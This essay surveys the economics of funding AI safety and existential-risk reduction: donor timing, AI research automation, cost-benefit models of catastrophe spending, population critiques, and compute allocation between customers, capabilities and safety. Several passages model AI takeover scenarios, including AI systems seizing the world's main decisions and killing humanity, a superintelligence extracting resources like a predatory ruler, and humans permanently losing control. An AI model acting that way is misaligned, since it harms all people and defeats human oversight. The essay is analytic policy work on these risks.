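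Anthropic has described a future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or 100,000. By Amdahl's law, people could then do at most 1% or 0.1% of the work themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that AI systems can't yet design their successors without people and won't necessarily be able to.

Automation would change the balance between money and people again. If funders can buy research by paying for computing power, they can spend a large budget without waiting for new recruits, and a dollar regains some of the value it lost. People whose work an AI system can do would become less scarce, while those who can choose the right question or tell when an AI system's result is wrong would become scarcer.

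A better measure of effort would then include computing power as well as people. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking, among other figures, the share of AI research spending that goes to capital instead of wages. They also want to know whether automation speeds up work on AI capabilities more than work on safety. If it speeds up both equally, safety researchers still do the same share of the total work but have fewer years to finish.

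Companies have strong commercial reasons to automate capabilities research first. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the company's prospectus closely and concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to build AI systems that improve themselves, and that it expects to lose to its rivals without them. Outside groups would need a lot of computing power to keep up, which large donations could buy.

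### Donors and job-seekers

A donor's main decision is when to give. In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman of SecureBio reasoned that if a lot of money is about to reach the charities you support, your donation is worth more before it arrives. Anthropic's employees can't give away most of their shares until spring, so other donors have a few months to give first.

The reasoning fails if AI shares collapse. Suppose the number of people grows by 21% next year. In the square-root model, a dollar given then would achieve 22% less than a dollar given today if total funding doubled, and 56% more if it halved. If those are the only two possibilities and delay does no harm, giving now is better only if the chance of a doubling is above about 71%. Delay probably does some harm, because early research has more time to be useful. A cautious donor could give most of the money now and keep the rest in investments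 unrelated to AI, to support organisations that lose their funding in a crash.

Small donors can also look for gaps that the large funders leave, such as political campaigns, newcomers who need a few thousand dollars, and groups that investigate AI companies and would rather not depend on money from AI shares. An extra $10,000 is unlikely to change what a programme does if it already has $20 million from Coefficient Giving.

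The shift favours working in the field over earning money to donate to it, but mainly for people with skills the field is short of. An experienced manager who can found an organisation, supervise ten researchers or assess grants would let funders spend a good deal of idle money. A recent graduate who needs mentoring takes up some of mentors' scarce time, at least at first, and will compete with the many others finishing fellowships this year.

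The source of an employer's money, and how long it will last, also matter to anyone taking a job in the field. An organisation that hires quickly in expectation of donations from unsold shares may have to lay people off if the share price falls. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told the Associated Press, in the report that KSL republished, that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. There will be many new donors, but for the next few years most of their money will depend on the share prices of one or two companies.

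## How much society should spend, and what should give way

Society spends too little on preventing existential catastrophes if the last dollar spent on it does more good than that dollar would in its best other use. Low spending doesn't by itself show that this is the case.

An easier test is whether the spending pays for itself. It does if

fall in risk per dollar × value of avoiding the catastrophe > $1

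Suppose the US government counts only the country's 340 million people and values each life at $10 million, as American agencies roughly do. Avoiding a catastrophe that would kill all of them is then worth $3.4 quadrillion, so a $1 billion programme breaks even if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by 1 in 3.4 million. If that chance starts at 1%, the programme has to reduce it by only one part in 34,000.

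A programme that passes this test does more good than it costs, but another programme may do better. If road safety would return $5 for every dollar, work on existential risk has to return more than $5 to be the better use of the money. Many governments accept a standard way of valuing lives, which is one half of the formula, but nobody has measured the other half, how far a billion dollars lowers the chance of human extinction. The models below mostly assume a number for it.

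### Two models of AI risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's GDP by reducing economic activity in response to a disease that killed around 0.3% of people. Many experts think the risk of death from AI over the next decade is at least that high. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person.

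His model has a single risk of extinction at the end of a ten-year period, and people choose what share of GDP to spend each year on reducing it. In the baseline, the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. The table shows the best level of spending in the baseline and when one assumption changes.

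| Assumption | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5 |

The best amount is lower in the fifth row because more effective spending achieves most of the possible reduction in risk with less money. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including a risk anywhere from 0 to 2%. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was very small or very hard to reduce. The claim that spending 1% of GDP on AI risk is worthwhile comes from these results.

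These results look too high, even if you accept all the inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000, at a GDP of $85,000 per person. In the baseline, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the model appears to count ten years of spending when it calculates the fall in risk, but only one year when it calculates the cost.

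If both sides cover ten years and the other baseline assumptions stay the same, the first dollar pays for itself only when the risk is above about 2.4%. In a rough recalculation of the simulations, it is then optimal to spend anything at all in fewer than a quarter of them, or in about half if the risk can be as high as 10%. People who think the risk is high still have a case for large spending. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, optimal spending in the corrected model is still about 8% of GDP a year.

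Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, instead imagine a planner who acts for all of humanity after AI systems have taken over the world's main decisions and raised economic growth to between 5% and 40% a year. Everyone dies at once if the systems' goals conflict with human survival from the start, or after 50 years if the goals are compatible with it at first but later prove impossible to correct. If each scenario has a 1% chance, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to eliminate both risks.

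The 10% figure is the low end. With 30% annual growth and a 3% annual discount rate, the planner would give up about 25% of consumption. But at that growth rate, doing so delays any given standard of living by only about a year. This is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a quarter of today's income, so these percentages are a poor guide to this year's budgets.

Growiec and Prettner also say that 10% holds even for someone as unworried as Yann LeCun, but this doesn't follow from their own numbers. They illustrate his view with a 50% chance that such powerful AI arrives and a 1% chance that it then takes over, which makes the overall risk about 0.01%. The calculation starts after the takeover, when the risk is about 2%, so someone with LeCun's view would pay far less today.

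Both models also assume that badly aimed, very powerful AI would be disastrous. Thompson (2026) questions this in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, using the economics of predatory government. A ruler who expects to stay in power takes only part of what people produce, because taking everything leaves less to take next year. By the same logic, a superintelligent system seeking resources might leave humans alive and productive. In Thompson's model, the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the system, they can't escape to a rival one, and the system ignores the future.

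This is a reason to lower the risk estimate somewhat, but only if people produce something useful to the system that it can't make more cheaply itself. Growiec and Prettner assume instead that machines can do every economically valuable task better than people.

### Paying for a result and getting it

The planner's willingness to pay is the highest price worth paying to remove the risk. It gives no information about whether safety research would remove it. Someone with a fatal disease might give all their savings for a cure, but that doesn't make an untested pill worth buying. Growiec and Prettner conclude from willingness to pay that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal", but they would also need to show that the next dollar of research lowers the risk enough to justify spending it.

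Jones includes the effect of spending, but he assumes its size. If spending a year's GDP removed only a tenth of the removable risk instead of half, optimal spending under his original formula would be zero. No experiment or historical record shows which figure is closer to the truth.

A further difficulty is that one percent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, more than 150 times what the main philanthropic funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. At $200,000 a person, it would pay for nearly 1.5 million workers in a field that probably has a few thousand. A donor can therefore learn little from an estimate of the best total about what another $10 million would do now. In addition, most of the cost of COVID-19 in Jones's comparison was lost economic activity, and a society could likewise "spend" on AI risk by developing AI more slowly or using less of it.

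Growiec and Prettner's planner would often choose not to build such AI. With moderate risk aversion, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would build it only if the chance of immediate extinction was below 0.28%, because people who are already rich gain little from more wealth but would still lose everything if they died. A less risk-averse planner would accept a much higher chance, over 45% in one version, so the result depends heavily on how much the extra wealth is worth.

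### What governments could justify

Governments already weigh lives against money, so the break-even test suits them well. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending far more than governments do now on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations don't matter. They begin with Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. Assuming these risks are independent and constant over time, they calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next ten years, which is ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

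Excluding nuclear war, the same method gives a risk of about 0.75%. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing that risk would be worth $75,000 to each American, or about $25 trillion in total. A programme that removed a hundredth of the risk would be worth $250 billion. Shulman and Thornley accept that the risk may be lower in this decade than in later ones, and Ord's estimates are judgements that nobody can check against a record of past extinctions. But if the true risk were a tenth as large, the same programme would still be worth $25 billion.

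Shulman and Thornley leave out future generations for a political reason. If the loss of all future people counts as overwhelmingly bad, the government should impose extreme burdens on people alive today for a tiny reduction in risk, and voters would never accept that. Shulman and Thornley expect a policy based on cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave the future great weight. The main exception is spending that does little for people alive today, such as refuges to help civilisation recover. They want governments to fund this too, but only as much as voters are willing to pay for.

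For pathogens, the standard estimate does depend on the future. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimates the chance of extinction in three ways. The first uses a survey at a 2008 conference, which gave a median of 2% for extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100. The second starts from the chance that research on dangerous pathogens causes a pandemic, between 0.016% and 0.8% a year, and assumes that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity. The third extrapolates from past terrorist attacks and wars, where events with ten times as many deaths are about three times rarer, and gives a yearly chance of about 1.4 in a million for terrorism and 0.5 in a million for war.

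The highest of these estimates is more than 10,000 times the lowest. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the estimates rough guesses and the 1 in 10,000 figure "somewhat arbitrary". They assume that $250 billion would remove 1% of the risk and that humanity would otherwise keep a population of 10 billion for a million years. On those assumptions, saving a year of life costs between 13 cents and $1,600, compared with the tens of thousands of dollars many governments would pay.

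Like Jones, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed how much the spending would reduce the risk, but for pathogens people can test parts of that assumption. Researchers can measure how many particles a respirator stops and how quickly a factory can make more of them. Nobody can yet run comparable tests on superintelligent AI. The $50 billion stockpile for essential workers that Blueprint Biosecurity modelled would cost a fifth as much as Millett and Snyder-Beattie's programme. If the stockpile removed even 1% of the risk, it would be five times as cost-effective as they assumed their programme would be.

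### Whether the future is as large as it looks

The philosopher David Thorstad believes that estimates like these are inflated by many orders of magnitude. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he accepts for the sake of argument that future people count as much as present ones, but objects to the way advocates calculate how many there will be.

He mainly criticizes Bostrom's calculation that cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives. The calculation holds only for cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe at any time in the next billion years. People alive now can mostly affect the risk in this century and perhaps the next few. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would have to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century, roughly 100,000 times lower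 than the 15 to 20% that many advocates estimate for this one. Even a tiny cut in cumulative risk may therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk per century, most of which later generations would have to make.

Thorstad's next objection concerns background risk, the danger from everything the programme doesn't address. Even if humanity survives an engineered pandemic, nuclear war or AI could still wipe it out. If the total risk is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive only four more centuries. Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives then falls to about 4 billion, and the same small cut in risk, made in this century alone, saves about 50 lives instead of 100 million.

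He recalculated the cost of saving a year of life with Millett and Snyder-Beattie's programme, this time assuming that it lowers the risk only in this century.

| Source of the risk estimate | Original cost | Total risk of 20% a century | Total risk of 1% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | under $5 | $250 to $1,000 | $50 or less |
| Dangerous research | $31 to $1,600 | $60,000 to $3.1 million | $3,000 to $150,000 |
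| Past attacks and wars | $18 to $50 | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

Thorstad compares these with about $100 for a year of life saved through the best global health charities. The biosecurity programme is more cost-effective than those charities only if the survey is right about pathogens and the total risk is low. Oddly, this means that the more dangerous advocates believe the world is in general, the less benefit they can claim for removing any one danger.

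They can avoid this by arguing that the danger is temporary. If the risk is high for a century or two and then falls to almost nothing, humanity will have a very long future if it survives that period, and Bostrom's calculation is roughly right again. So the case for astronomical stakes requires a high risk now and a very low one later. Some people expect that, for example because well-designed AI could protect humanity from other threats, but this is a separate claim about the future and needs its own defence.

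Thorstad's last objection is that the future population may be small even without a catastrophe. Women now have about 2.3 children each on average, compared with more than 5 in 1965, and most rich countries have for decades been well below the two or so needed to keep the population steady. Demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then fall. If fertility settled at 1.66 children per woman, only another 20 to 30 billion people would ever be born.

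Groups that have many children might eventually reverse the decline in fertility, or new technology might make raising children easier. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that washing machines and disposable nappies didn't stop the decline. He also argues that even if people settle other planets, they will have no reason to hurry on to the next one while there is plenty of room. He added slower settlement to a model that compares spending $1 million on global health with spending it on preventing extinction. Global health was then the better use of the money whenever the risk of extinction was above about 0.15% a century, down from about 1.3% before the change.

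The population argument is weaker than the other two because it extends a trend of a few decades over many centuries. Even a small chance that the trend reverses can account for most of the expected number of future people. For example, a 1% chance of 10^14 future people adds 10^12 to the expected number, over 30 times Thorstad's 30 billion. The background risk argument is harder to answer this way, since the risk applies however many children people have.

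None of these objections affects an argument that counts only people alive today, such as Shulman and Thornley's. Eight billion deaths would be a huge loss even if humanity had no long future. The amount of spending that present lives can justify depends on the size of the risk. If people alive now have an average of 40 years left, and the catastrophe could come at any time in the next century, they would lose about eight years each on average, because many would already have died of other causes. With the survey's 2% risk, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion programme would save a year of life for about $20,000, which many rich countries would consider good value. With the risk estimates based on research accidents or past wars, each year of life saved would cost more than $2 million.

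That calculation leaves out smaller pandemics, which the same masks and detectors would also help control. Including them would lower the price, perhaps by a lot. But for someone who thinks that pathogens pose a tiny risk of extinction, the case for spending on the very worst ones depends on counting future generations.

### Other causes

A donor faces a harder test than a government. Thorstad cites GiveWell's estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets can save a life from malaria. At that price, $1 billion would save 200,000 people. To save as many in expectation among the 8 billion alive today, $1 billion spent on reducing existential risk would have to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 40,000. That is 85 times the reduction the US government needed to break even. So a programme can be a good use of public money that would otherwise save American lives at $10 million each, but a poor choice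 for a donor who would otherwise pay for bed nets.

A small field may still pass the donor's test. In the earlier example, a person's ten years of work on AI safety saved about 14,000 lives in expectation, assuming a 5% risk of extinction and an invented range for how much work the problem needs. At $200,000 a year, the work would cost about $140 per life saved. Bed nets would be better only if the example overstated the value of the work more than 35-fold. An error that large is quite possible, because there is so little evidence about how much work the problem needs.

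Adding 30 billion future lives would lower the bar from 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 190,000. That changes the result by a factor of about five, while disagreement about how well safety research works could easily change it by a factor of 100. Global health also has diminishing returns, so spending tens of billions of dollars a year on bed nets would not keep saving a life for every $5,000.

Climate change is a different kind of alternative because people can measure much of what the money does. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage and a project prevents a tonne for $50. Each dollar then does $4 of good, so AI safety would have to do more good than that per dollar to be the better choice. Jones points out that his method would also work for climate change, though most of the damage that climate policy prevents is much less severe than extinction.

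Money for work on existential risk could also come from a tax on AI rather than from another charitable cause. The companies that build advanced AI keep most of the profit, while everyone else bears part of the risk. Jones therefore thinks the market is almost certainly inefficient without government intervention, and he asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. Such a tax could also slow the AI development that creates the risk.

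### Customers or capability research

An AI company that devotes more computing power to safety has less for serving customers or building more capable models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this choice for one company over 18 months of very rapid progress. The period begins when AI can do a software engineer's job and ends when it outperforms the top human experts. At the start, 50% of the company's computing power goes to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. If nothing changes, the chance in the model that humans permanently lose control of AI is 75%.

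A regulator then lets the company take computing power from customers for safety work, up to a loss of 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period, or about two months' worth. Most of the extra safety work comes early, relative to what customers keep, because knowledge gained early reduces all the danger that follows. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or to 14% if it starts at 25%. The best rule Gan tested that also took computing power from capability research did less than one percentage point better.

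Taking resources from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives, but it exposes people to each dangerous model for longer. Customers also have to wait longer for the best models and for the computing power that capability research will free up when it finishes.

Whether it is better to take computing power from customers or from capability research depends mainly on how much of the released power customers can use. If they can use all of it at once, their share jumps from 45% to 95% when the research finishes, so they lose a lot with every month of delay, and it is better to take the computing power from them now. If the chips suit only training, customers stay at 45% and lose little by waiting. In the main version of the model, the dividing line is a share of 63.5%, below which capability research should give up computing power as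 well.

This line moves when a regulator demands more from customers, because they have less left to give up and each further cut hurts them more. If the company may take three times as much from them, capability research becomes the better source of computing power for safety work, however much customers could use later. The same is true if capability research starts with more than about 64% of the computing power. Gan notes that, according to one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. If those accounts are representative, capability research should supply more of the computing power for safety work than the main result suggests.

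The probabilities are assumptions, most of which Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The fall from 75% to 51% is therefore no evidence that safety research works this well. The scenario does show that when the assumed risk is this high, extra safety work can pass the break-even test even if its effectiveness is very uncertain. Suppose that customers value the company's services over the 18 months at $500 billion, and so lose about $58 billion. Suppose also that losing control would kill everyone. Counting only American lives, a fall in risk of 0.0017 percentage points would justify the loss, and the model gives a fall of 24 points. Extra safety work could then be thousands of times less effective than Gan assumes and still be justified.

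Getting companies to do this may be the harder problem. In Gan's model, the regulator controls one company, and a 12-month cap on any delay represents competition from rivals. A real regulator would have to deal with several companies in more than one country and tell safety research apart from capability research, although some work is both. If a company relabels capability research as safety work, customers lose services and more dangerous models arrive sooner.
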